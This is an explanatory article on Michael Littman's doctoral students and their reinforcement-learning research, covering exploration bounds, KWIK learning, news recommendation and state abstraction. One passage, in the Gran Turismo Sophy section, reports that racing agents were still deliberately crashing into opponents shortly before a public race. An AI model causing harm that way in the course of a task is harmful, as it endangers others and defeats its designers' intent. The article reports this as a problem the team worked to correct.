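# Michael Littman's doctoral students and the research they carried forward

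## Who were Littman's doctoral students, and where did they go?

Michael Littman is a computer scientist at Brown University. He works on reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. He earned his doctorate at Brown in 1996 under Leslie Pack Kaelbling, and that year they published a survey of the field with Andrew Moore. He taught at Duke University until 1999, worked at AT&T from 2000 to 2002, and then spent ten years as a professor at Rutgers University, the last three as head of department. He returned to Brown in 2012. From 2022 to 2025 he ran the artificial intelligence division of the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, and in 2025 he became Brown's first Associate Provost for Artificial Intelligence. Between 2000 and 2022, 24 people earned doctorates under him.

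### The problem most of them worked on

Most of the theses start from a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a small robot is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. Square 1 has a weak charger and square 4 has a strong one. The robot can go left or right. Each move works with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays where it is. Reaching the weak charger gives a reward of 0.5, and reaching the strong one gives a reward of 1. Either ends the run, and every other step gives no reward. The robot starts in square 2, next to the weak charger.

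A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Always go right" is one policy and "always go left" is another. To compare them we need the value function V, the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state under a given policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. Let γ be 0.9. Under "always go right", the value of square 3 satisfies

V(3) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(3),

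because the robot either reaches the charger or slips and faces the same situation one step later. So V(3) is about 0.98. For square 2,

V(2) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(3) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(2),

which comes to about 0.86. Under "always go left", square 2 is worth only about 0.49, so the robot should ignore the nearer charger. With γ at 0.4 the order flips: going right is worth about 0.30 and going left about 0.43. Researchers also use a second value, Q, which attaches to a state and an action together: the value of taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

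All this assumes that the robot already has the numbers. A learner has to discover them, and a robot that finds the weak charger first and keeps returning to it may never learn what is in square 4. Real problems also have too many states to treat one at a time. And somebody has to decide what earns a reward, or praise the robot when it turns the right way. Much of what Littman's students wrote is about these difficulties.

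### The 24 doctorates

Littman's page at Brown University lists two doctoral students who graduated from Duke, 14 from Rutgers and eight from Brown. Both Duke students finished in 2000, after he had left, and six of the Rutgers students finished in 2013 or 2014, when he was already at Brown. Three of the Rutgers students had a second adviser: Wade Trappe for Brian Russell, Matthew Stone for Michael Wunder, and Haym Hirsh for Sergiu Goschin.

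The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public database of who supervised whom, has a shorter list. Its entry, *Michael Lederman Littman*, includes only 11 students, leaving out Walsh and all of his Brown graduates except David Abel. It also dates Vukosi Marivate's degree to 2015, while Littman gives 2014. The project invites readers to submit missing students, so probably nobody has submitted these.

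A dagger in the table marks a position whose source is the person's own page or an employer's. Littman is the source for the other positions.

| Name | Degree | Thesis subject | Latest post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Jiang | Duke, 2000 | Expanding search queries | Virtu Financial |
| Stephen Majercik | Duke, 2000 | Planning under uncertainty | Emeritus professor, Bowdoin |
| Alexander Strehl | Rutgers, 2007 | Exploration with guarantees | Formerly Facebook |
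| Fancong Zeng | Rutgers, 2007 | Resolving deadlocks | Microsoft |
| Bethany Edmunds (née Leffler) | Rutgers, 2008 | Generalizing from perception | Professor, Northeastern, Vancouver |
| Brian Russell | Rutgers, 2008 | Routing in wireless networks | On sabbatical; formerly Rutgers lecturer |
| Lihong Li | Rutgers, 2009 | Unified theory of reinforcement learning | Meta, since 2025† |
| Carlos Diuk | Rutgers, 2010 | Object-oriented representations | Meta† |
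| Ali Nouri | Rutgers, 2010 | Exploration in continuous spaces | Google |
| Thomas Walsh | Rutgers, 2010 | Learning relational models | Sony AI† |
| John Asmuth | Rutgers, 2013 | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Two Sigma |
| Ari Weinstein | Rutgers, 2013 | Planning in continuous MDPs | Google DeepMind |
| Michael Wunder | Rutgers, 2013 | Strategic reasoning | Google |
| Monica Babeș-Vroman | Rutgers, 2014 | Inverse reinforcement learning | Visiting professor, The Master's University |
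| Sergiu Goschin | Rutgers, 2014 | Stochastic dilemmas | Google |
| Vukosi Marivate | Rutgers, 2014 | Evaluating reinforcement learning | Professor, University of Pretoria† |
| Stephen Brawner | Brown, 2018 | Personalized robots and smart homes | Independent consultant |
| David Abel | Brown, 2020 | Theory of abstraction | Google DeepMind† |
| Kavosh Asadi | Brown, 2020 | Smoothness in large problems | Amazon |
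| Guan Wang | Brown, 2020 | Learning from language and feedback | Co-founder, Learnable.ai |
| Lucas Lehnert | Brown, 2021 | Reusable state representations | Assistant professor, University of Saskatchewan |
| Sam Saarinen | Brown, 2021 | Adaptive testing | Founder, Edapt Technologies |
| Carl Trimbach | Brown, 2021 | Teaching hard learning problems | Grainger |
| Jun Ki Lee | Brown, 2022 | Explaining agents by comparing policies | Research professor, Seoul National University |

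Eleven of the 24 thesis titles contain the words "reinforcement learning", and several other theses are also about it. Jiang's and Zeng's seem furthest from it. Most of the students went to companies. According to these entries, five are at Google or Google DeepMind, and only six hold or held a professorship as their latest post.

Littman's list is undated and out of date in places. It still places Li at Amazon, but Li's CV shows a move to Meta in 2025, after jobs at Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It also places Diuk at Facebook. His homepage, where he uses the name Diuk-Wasser, calls the employer Meta, a name the company adopted in late 2021, so the homepage is at least that recent. Abel's homepage, also undated, lists him as a senior research scientist and adds an honorary fellowship at the University of Edinburgh. *Thomas Walsh*, a Sony AI staff profile whose newest entry is from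 December 2023, lists Walsh as a senior research scientist too. The most recent source is *So what else can I tell you about AI?* (Marivate, 2026), an August essay that Marivate signed as director of Pretoria's African Institute of Data Science and AI. The table relies only on Littman's undated list for Weinstein, Asadi and Lehnert, and gives only a past job for Strehl, so the positions for those four are best read as "last known".

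### Ho, MacGlashan and Subramanian

Mark Ho was not Littman's doctoral student, although Littman co-authored five of the 13 journal articles on Ho's 2023 CV. Ho received his doctorate in cognitive science from Brown in 2018. Joseph Austerweil chaired his committee, and Littman served on it with Michael Frank and Fiery Cushman. Ho's homepage describes the doctorate as work with Austerweil and Cushman, and a separate 2015 master's degree in computer science as work with Littman. He joined Stevens Institute of Technology in 2023. The Deep RL Course's *Mark Ho*, an undated speaker page that appears to be later, lists him as an assistant professor of psychology at New York University.

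James MacGlashan earned his doctorate at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, before working as a postdoctoral researcher at Brown from 2013 to 2016, according to Sony AI's *James MacGlashan*. He created BURLAP, an early open-source library for reinforcement learning that carries the names of both universities. Littman was an adviser for Kaushik Subramanian's master's degree in electrical and computer engineering at Rutgers, but Subramanian earned his doctorate at Georgia Tech under Charles Isbell and Andrea Thomaz.

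So none of them belongs among the 24, but any account of the research should include them because they wrote a fair amount of it with Littman and his students.

### Sony AI and Gran Turismo Sophy

Walsh, MacGlashan and Subramanian all went on to Sony AI, which Sony founded in April 2020, and worked there on Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races cars in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Walsh and Subramanian had already written a 2010 paper with Littman and Diuk. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) credits six people, including these three, with leading the research and development, but does not separate their individual contributions.

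The agent faces the same problem as the corridor robot, but at 300 kilometres an hour. Its state includes the motion of its own car and its neighbours and about six seconds of track ahead. Ten times a second, it chooses one number for throttle or brake and another for steering. One neural network represents the policy. Others estimate the value of each action by predicting the whole distribution of possible future rewards, whereas older methods predict only the average. Without this change, the agent would not have beaten the best human lap on the Lago Maggiore track.

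The team had more trouble with the rewards. Rewarding the agent for progress along the track made it fast, but it would stay behind a quick opponent rather than risk passing, so the team added a bonus for gaining ground on other cars. Teaching it manners was harder still, because human stewards judge a collision in context, while the game records only that two cars touched. When the team tried to model blame more accurately, test drivers and stewards found the results much too aggressive. In the end the team penalized the agent for every collision it was in, whoever caused it, and more heavily for the ones that looked unacceptable. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy, Five Years On* (2026) adds that a week before the first public race the agents were still crashing into opponents on purpose.

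In that race, in July 2021, four of the world's best players beat four copies of the agent 86 points to 70. The team then enlarged the network and improved the training, and the agents won the October rematch 104 to 52. The match was not quite even, because the agent knew the exact position and speed of nearby cars, including those behind it, while a human has to check the mirrors. But its strategy was poor, and it would pass at the first chance even when that left an opponent room to pass straight back.

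Their later papers give a clearer picture of what each of the three did. The agent learns from a store of past experience, and sampling it uniformly can make learning slow and unstable, so Walsh and colleagues sorted the store into tables by event to keep rare situations represented in the training data. Another of Walsh's papers is about choosing efficient tests when training has produced too many good policies to try them all. MacGlashan co-wrote Sony AI's account of how the agent learned sportsmanship, and was first author of a paper on breaking a value function into parts so that designers can better see why an agent fails. Subramanian leads a team on the project, and Sony AI's page *Kaushik Subramanian* lists him on papers from 2025 about automated reward design and racing using camera input.

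The agent became a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7 in November 2023, when it could drive about 340 cars. Version 3.0 came out in December 2025 in a paid add-on, and by July 2026 the agent could drive well over 500 cars. It has also been used in new research. In one 2025 study, a version limited to a camera and motion sensors on its own car finished first against 19 opponents, even from the back of the grid. That answers much of the earlier complaint that the agent relied on privileged information. In another study, a language model wrote the reward function from a plain description, and the resulting agents were competitive with the original. This account comes from Sony AI, which built the agent, though its race scores agree with the 2022 paper.

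### Marivate and African languages

Marivate wrote his thesis on how to evaluate reinforcement learning, then mostly left the subject. Since 2015 he has worked on natural language processing (the part of computer science that deals with human language) for languages with little digital text. *Beyond the symbols*, the University of Pretoria's report of his inaugural lecture, says that English makes up 53% of internet content and local African languages 0.02%.

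Marivate works on methods that get more out of small datasets and on collecting more data. The African Next Voices project is gathering 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages, including isiZulu, Xitsonga and Tshivenda, to improve speech recognition and synthesis. Much of his other work is organizing. He co-founded the start-up Lelapa AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly meeting of African machine-learning researchers that began with a small group in late 2016 and drew more than 1,000 people to Lagos in August 2026.

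Marivate has also taken a public position on data ownership. In *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, Okorie and Marivate (2024) argue that AI producers should pay more attention to the communities whose data they use. Open data helps researchers with few resources, but it also lets outsiders take what a community made. In response, Marivate's group has worked with the law scholar Chijioke Okorie on the Nwulite Obodo licence, which is meant to make the sharing of African datasets fairer.

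In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed Marivate to its new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as BusinessTech's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate appointed to UN Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) reported. The panel has 40 members, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office, and will report every year on the technology's opportunities and risks. In his August essay Marivate wants AI to serve "local sovereignty", by which he means that a country should be able to choose where to build its own capacity and where, for good reasons, to leave the building to others. He rejects the advice that the work is too hard for most countries and best left to a few powerful ones. He doesn't propose a particular law or treaty, but asks for money and room for the people already doing the work locally, so that a speaker of isiNdebele or Swiss German gets a language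 model that works.

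## How can a learner explore without wasting experience?

A learner that always repeats what has worked, like the corridor robot that keeps returning to the weak charger, can miss something better. A learner that never stops trying things at random will lose reward long after it has enough data to act well. Several of Littman's Rutgers students looked for algorithms that avoid both mistakes and tried to prove how much experience those algorithms need.

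Sometimes random moves are enough. From square 2, a robot that turns left or right with equal probability ends a third of its runs at the strong charger, so it soon has plenty of data about both chargers. But suppose the strong charger is 20 correct moves away, and any wrong turn sends the robot back to the start. Then random moves reach it in about one attempt in a million. A guarantee that holds for every MDP has to cover cases like this one.

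### Counting the bad steps

Sham Kakade proposed a way to measure the cost of exploration in a 2003 doctoral thesis. Let ε be a small loss that we are willing to accept. Step t is a bad step if

V^{A_t}(s_t) < V\*(s_t) − ε,

where s_t is the agent's current state, V\* is the value of the best policy from there, and A_t is what the learner will actually do from that point on, including any further learning. Kakade's measure, the "sample complexity of exploration", is the total number of bad steps.

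An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number is below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The δ allows for the chance that the learner's experience is misleading, and the ε is needed because no finite amount of data can identify the best policy with certainty.

The definition puts no limit on when the bad steps happen. Strehl and Littman (2008) point out in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* that an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its world, and will make new mistakes when it gets there. The definition also gives little weight to mistakes that can't be undone. A robot that falls down a stairwell in its first minute counts as near-optimal afterwards if it does about as well as possible from the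 bottom. But Strehl and Littman showed that PAC-MDP algorithms also do well on a more natural measure, the average gap between the best possible value of each state visited and the discounted reward the agent actually collected from there.

### R-MAX and interval estimation

The first efficient exploration algorithms came from outside Littman's group. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published E3 in 2002, and Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published R-MAX the same year.

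R-MAX counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a threshold m, R-MAX gives that action the highest value any action could have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. After m tries, it uses the average reward and transition frequencies from those tries instead. It then finds the best policy for this partly assumed MDP and follows it.

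Suppose the corridor robot starts by going left. After m tries, the estimate for "left" drops far below 10. The estimate for "right" is still 10, so the robot turns right, and the same process eventually takes it to square 4. Researchers call this principle "optimism in the face of uncertainty." When the agent tries an action with a high estimate, either the action turns out to be good or the agent gets data that lowers the estimate.

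R-MAX is crude because it doesn't use an action's results until it has tried the action m times, even if the first few results were terrible. Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation (MBIE) adjusts more gradually. It extends a method for choosing among slot machines, which computes a range that probably contains each machine's average payout and plays the machine whose range reaches highest. MBIE computes such ranges for the rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP, and plans with the most favourable model they allow.

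A simpler version, MBIE-EB, adds an exploration bonus to each value:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a).

Here R̂ is the average reward so far for action a in state s, T̂ is the observed frequency of each next state s′, the maximum is over the next action a′, and n(s,a) is the number of times the learner has tried a in s. Without the last term, the bonus, this is the usual equation for the value of acting optimally in the observed model. The bonus shrinks with the square root of n because the likely error of an average does too, so four times as many tries halve the bonus.

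Strehl and Littman proved that both versions are PAC-MDP, but with the same bound as R-MAX apart from logarithmic factors, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer them. MBIE is provably better than R-MAX on an easier problem, an MDP that amounts to a row of slot machines, because it can drop a clearly poor machine early. They also report that MBIE and MBIE-EB "greatly outperform" Delayed Q-learning in practice. Their proof requires the algorithm to ignore all data after the first m tries of an action, but in experiments it did better with m very large or infinite.

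### Delayed Q-learning

The algorithms so far all store a model of the MDP. A full model has a probability for every combination of state, action and next state, which makes S²A numbers, while there are only SA values of Q. Kakade had left open whether learning to act well must take as long as learning the model. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it need not. Their algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, works as follows:

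1. Set every estimate Q(s,a) to 1/(1 − γ), and give every state-action pair a LEARN flag that starts as true.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest estimate.
3. If the flag for that pair is true, add a sample to its running total: the reward just received, plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.
4. After m samples, take the average. If it is at least 2ε₁ below the current estimate, where ε₁ is a small constant, replace the estimate with the average plus ε₁. Otherwise leave the estimate alone. Either way, start a new total.
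5. If the attempt failed, and no other estimate changed while the samples were coming in, set the flag to false. When any estimate changes, set all the flags back to true.

Averaging m samples removes most of the random error, and the extra ε₁ keeps each estimate above the true value with high probability, so the algorithm is unlikely to reject a good action. An estimate starts at 1/(1 − γ), cannot go below zero, and falls by at least ε₁ each time it changes, so it can change at most 1/(ε₁(1 − γ)) times. The flags prevent an endless series of failed attempts to update an estimate. At any moment, either the agent's policy is near-optimal or the agent has a fair chance of soon meeting an estimate that is much too high, which can happen only a limited number of times.

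This was the first algorithm without a stored model to be proved PAC-MDP. Strehl, Li and Littman later qualified the "model-free" label in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009). Each update is equivalent to a calculation with a rough model built from the last m samples, so in a sense the algorithm builds a small model, uses it once and discards it.

The 2009 paper also puts the bounds side by side. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of bad steps is at most

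- SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) for Delayed Q-learning
- S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) for R-MAX.

Dividing the first bound by the second gives 1/(Sε(1 − γ)²). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 this is 1,000/S, so Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only when there are more than about 1,000 states. The paper also proves that in the worst case any algorithm needs on the order of SA/ε² steps, so Delayed Q-learning's dependence on the number of states is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

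These numbers are far too large to use. At 1,000 states, both bounds come to 10¹⁵ steps for each available action. Even for the four-square corridor, with δ = 0.05, the 2006 paper's formula for m requires about 700 million samples of an action before the first attempt to change its estimate. Strehl, Li and Littman accept that worst-case bounds can be too conservative for MDPs found in practice, but defend the analysis as a guide to designing more practical methods. They also point out that it gets much tighter when the MDP has structure, as in the models that Leffler, Diuk and Walsh worked on.

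### Better bounds since then

Theorists have greatly reduced the bounds on how much experience a learner needs. Prashant and Easwaran (2025), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Sample-Efficiency using Local Approximation*, build directly on Delayed Q-learning. Because of discounting, a change in one state's value hardly affects the values of states many moves away. So when an estimate changes, their version switches the LEARN flags back on only in nearby states. Their bound is SA/(ε³(1 − γ)³), again leaving out logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is a million steps per state-action pair, compared with a trillion under the 2006 bound.

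Prashant and Easwaran tested the algorithm on simplified versions of Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation, with 50 to 2,000 states. It converged faster than Delayed Q-learning and three other methods, but it needs a known distance between states, which some problems lack. They also require accurate values in every state after a fixed number of steps, while Kakade's measure counts bad steps whenever they occur, so the two bounds don't limit quite the same thing.

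The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rate of SAH³/ε² for tasks that come in episodes of H steps. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000 per state-action pair. The episodic setting is easier in one way, because the agent gets a fresh start after each episode.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) extends R-MAX to rewards that depend on what happened earlier, such as a payment for delivering a parcel that the robot must first have collected. A small automaton keeps track of the relevant history. The new algorithm, QR-Max, learns how the world works separately from how the automaton works, whereas R-MAX, run on every combination of world state and automaton state, would have to relearn the world for each automaton state. Suppose there are 100 world states, four actions and five automaton states,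 and R-MAX must try each action 100 times in every combination of states. It would need 200,000 tries in all, while QR-Max would need 40,500 if the automaton is deterministic. The proof that QR-Max is PAC-MDP follows the standard argument, which limits how often an agent can run into something it has not yet learned.

### Knowing what it knows

That argument depends on distinguishing what the learner can already predict accurately from what it can't. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) turned this distinction into a standalone definition, which they called KWIK.

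A KWIK learner receives a series of inputs. For each one, it must either give a prediction within ε of the truth or answer "I don't know" and then see the outcome, possibly with noise. A run fails if even one prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also stay below a fixed bound. These guarantees must hold for any series of inputs, even one an opponent picks. This matters for exploration because an agent's choices determine what it sees.

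The paper's example is about finding the cheapest of three paths. Each edge of a path has three known numbers, and its cost is the sum of those numbers after multiplying each by a hidden weight. The hidden weights are [1, 2, 0], so an edge marked [1, 1, 1] costs 3. Every path has four such edges, plus the ones in this table:

| Path | Other edges | True cost | Cost if the weights were [1, 1, 1] |
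|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper first gives the bottom path's cost as 15, but its own edge costs add up to 14.)

The agent begins with the middle path because it has the fewest edges. It finds that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Suppose it then fits weights to this data. The weights [1, 1, 1] fit perfectly and make the other two paths appear to have higher total costs, so the agent takes the middle path forever and never sees anything that contradicts its guess.

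A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the data. Since [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], that edge must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. An edge marked [0, 0, 0] costs nothing, so the bottom path must cost 14. But no combination of the observed edges gives [0, 0, 1], so the cost of the top path is unknown. The agent optimistically assumes that this edge costs nothing and tries the path. The assumption is correct, so the agent has found the path that costs 12, and it can now solve for all three weights. With three weights, a KWIK learner can take a wrong path at most three times.

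Noise makes this much harder. With d weights and noisy costs, the paper's bound rises from d to about d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. For three weights and ε = 0.1, that is an increase from three to 270,000.

KWIK is useful mainly because learners can be combined. To learn a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, a learner needs to answer "I don't know" about 185 times. Combining one coin learner for each combination of state, action and next state gives a learner for the whole MDP, and Li and colleagues note that most of the efficient algorithms already did this. With further layers, a learner can also discover which parts of a state affect which others.

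KWIK's ban on mistakes can make learning much slower. Suppose the learner has to find out which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold for the answer to be "true". If it may make mistakes, it can guess "false" whenever it is unsure, and it will be wrong at most n + 1 times. Under KWIK, it may have to answer "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 conditions, that is roughly a million "I don't know" answers, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

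KWIK also assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. In the path example, the costs are a weighted sum. If they weren't, the learner could deduce a cost with complete confidence and be wrong. The 2008 paper lists learning without this assumption as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, answered it with a version of KWIK that tolerates some error in the model. They proved that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner still gives an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, but found that learning can be substantially slower, even for simple problems.

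### Counting screens that never repeat

Researchers later applied the bonus from MBIE-EB to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to handle very large problems. In an Atari game, the agent may rarely see exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one, and nearly every screen would look equally new.

Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They trained a model to assign a probability to each screen, then measured how much that probability rose after the model trained on the screen once more. If the probability doubles, the screen is nearly new, and the pseudo-count is 1. If it rises by only 1%, the model must have trained on many similar screens, and the pseudo-count is about 100. They used the pseudo-counts in a variant of MBIE-EB, citing Strehl and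 Littman.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) describes a version in which the agent trains on the game's own reward plus a constant times 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count. Before scaling, the bonus is 1 for the nearly new screen and 0.1 for the familiar one. Others found simpler ways to count. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Tang and colleagues gave similar screens the same short code and counted the codes, and tried this on Atari games and continuous control tasks. Strehl and Littman's guarantee does not carry over, because the proof needs a finite table of states and a separate count for every action in each state.

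### Li's work in industry

Lihong Li took the same idea to Yahoo!, where the problem was choosing which news article to feature on the front page for each visitor. A site that shows only articles with a good record will never collect data on new ones. This is a contextual bandit problem, which is simpler than an MDP because the article shown to one visitor does not affect who comes next.

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) proposed the LinUCB algorithm. It describes each visitor by six numbers. Five measure how closely the visitor matches each of five groups with similar tastes, and the sixth is always 1. For each article, LinUCB fits a linear formula that predicts the chance of a click from these numbers. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and shows the article with the highest total. The bonus is α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where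 x is the visitor's six numbers, A summarizes the visitors who have already seen the article, and α is a constant. If x contained only the constant 1, the bonus after n showings would be α/√(n + 1), which is almost the same as the bonus in MBIE-EB. With all six numbers, an article that the site has shown many times to one group can still get a large bonus for a visitor from another group.

The team tested LinUCB on recorded traffic. In May 2009 Yahoo! had shown randomly chosen articles to a random sample of visitors. The researchers went through these records in order and had LinUCB choose an article for each visitor. If its choice matched the article Yahoo! had shown, they kept the visit and noted whether the visitor had clicked. Otherwise they discarded the visit, so with K articles to choose from, they kept about one visit in K. The researchers proved that the results are the same on average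 as in a live test, as long as visits are independent and come from an unchanging population.

They used one day of about 4.7 million visits to tune the algorithms and a later week of about 36 million to test them. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm, and its advantage was greater when data was scarce. The standard algorithm treats all visitors alike, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of better exploration from the benefit of knowing something about the visitor.

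The replay test may have mattered as much as the algorithm. Li developed it further in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), then worked on the harder problem of off-policy evaluation in MDPs, which means estimating how well one policy would do from data that another policy produced. Simple replay fails there because too few records match the new policy at every step. With ten random options at each step, only one five-step record in 100,000 would match. Papers that Li co-wrote in 2018 and 2019 avoid matching whole sequences by estimating how much more or less often the new policy would visit each state than the policy that produced the data. According to Li's CV, this research at Google was aimed at uses such as healthcare, where trying out a bad policy could do harm.

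At Amazon, Li led the use of reinforcement learning to train the language models behind Rufus, the company's shopping assistant, after their initial training. This work aimed to make the models better at reasoning and acting as agents, and to fit them to customers' preferences and Amazon's policies. Li also led work on predicting long-term effects on customers from short experiments, which is close to the off-policy problem. The CV is the only source for the Amazon work and includes no results.

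## Which details of the world can an agent ignore?

Most of the bounds on exploration grow with the number of states, and every detail in a state multiplies that number. Suppose the corridor robot's camera also reports the colour of a lamp, which changes at random among ten colours. The robot makes decisions only in squares 2 and 3, but it now has 20 states there instead of two. If it must try each of two actions 100 times in every state, R-MAX needs 4,000 tries instead of 400, because it learns separately for each lamp colour.

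A state abstraction is a mapping, written φ, that groups states so that the agent can treat each group as one state. Here φ would keep the square and drop the colour. The agent then learns and plans in a smaller abstract MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages over the states in each group.

Those averages can lead to a bad policy. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left to room A or right to room B, and going right gives an immediate reward of 0.1. In both rooms the best action is to press a button, which ends the run and gives a reward of 1 in room A but only 0.2 in room B. If the rooms are merged because they share a best action, pressing the button in the merged room gives an average reward of 0.6, whichever way the robot came. With γ at 0.9, going right appears to be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 and going left 0.54. The robot therefore goes right, which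 is actually worth 0.28, while going left is worth 0.9.

### Five rules for merging states

By the early 2000s, researchers had proposed many rules for deciding which states to merge. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted them into five classes according to what merged states must have in common. For each class, they examined whether planning in the abstract MDP gives a policy that is optimal in the original one, and whether Q-learning still works. Q-learning, the standard algorithm on which Delayed Q-learning is based, adjusts its estimate of Q a little after every step instead of waiting for m samples.

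The table lists the classes from the finest, which keeps the most states separate, to the coarsest. The answers come from the summary of the theory in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman.

| What merged states must share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of moving to each group | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Q under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
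| Q under the optimal policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but the action with the highest estimate is optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Ignoring the lamp colours passes even the strictest test, but merging the two rooms passes only the loosest, because the rooms share only their best action. A policy that presses the button in both rooms still takes the best action in each, and Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may work with this kind of abstraction. Problems arise when the agent computes values for the merged room.

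When merged states share the best action and its value, their worse actions can still differ in value. The estimate for a worse action then depends on which of the merged states the agent has been visiting, and that changes as the agent learns. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed, the estimates converge.

Coarser rules can leave far fewer states to plan over. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world whose state records a row, a column, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have d possible values, and the agent can raise either one by taking a penalty. The counter has no effect on anything. The penalty for raising the colour is larger when the colour is already high, so a rule that preserves every optimal Q value has to keep the colour, even though the best action never depends on it. If d is 100, each cell has 10,000 combinations of colour and counter. Preserving optimal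 Q values reduces these to 100, and preserving only the best action and its value reduces them to one. The loosest rule also drops the row, which makes planning fail.

An agent doesn't know the optimal values until it has solved the problem, and by then it doesn't need an abstraction. Walsh and colleagues suggested solving several small problems from the same family, then keeping every feature that mattered in any of them and ignoring the rest in larger problems. If there are too few small problems, this method can discard a feature that matters only occasionally.

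The theory has been useful well beyond grid worlds. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) describes a robot that looks at only part of a scene at a time. Its designers showed that this preserves optimal Q values, so the 2006 result on Q-learning applies. They could not test the robot without abstraction for comparison because the system ran out of memory. Algorithms that learn a model needed more work because the usual guarantees did not cover an agent that sees only abstract states, as Starre, Loog and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022).

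### Objects and relations

Carlos Diuk found another way for an agent to apply what it learns in one place to other places. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) describes the world as a set of objects, and the agent learns how each kind of object affects the others.

They tested this on the Taxi problem, in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid must pick up a passenger at one of four marked places and drop them off at another. The taxi can be in any of 25 cells, the passenger can be at any of the four places or in the taxi, and there are four destinations, which makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. An ordinary learner has to discover separately for each cell whether driving north works. In an object-oriented MDP, driving north moves the taxi up one cell unless a wall touches it on the north side, and every wall works the same way.

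Their algorithm, DOORMAX, writes each situation as a string of seven digits. The first four record whether a wall touches the taxi to the north, south, east and west, and the other three describe the passenger and the destination. Suppose driving east moves the taxi one cell in situations 1001001 and 1000001. The strings differ only in the fourth digit, so a wall to the west must be irrelevant, and DOORMAX stores the rule as 100\*001. When it has no prediction, it assumes the best outcome, as R-MAX does.

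Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored R-MAX, a version of R-MAX that represents a state as separate variables and receives a list of which variables affect which. They also built a ten-by-ten version of the problem with eight marked places and 7,200 states. The table shows how many steps each algorithm took to learn an optimal policy for six test positions, averaged over 100 runs.

| | 500 states | 7,200 states |
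|---|---|---|
| DOORMAX | 529 | 821 |
| Factored R-MAX | 1,676 | 19,866 |

When the number of states grew 14-fold, DOORMAX needed only 1.55 times as much experience. But its computation time per step rose 21-fold, to about 0.29 seconds, nearly as long as its rival took. The researchers had also chosen the relations themselves, so much of the gain comes from their already knowing that touching a wall matters and that the wall's position doesn't.

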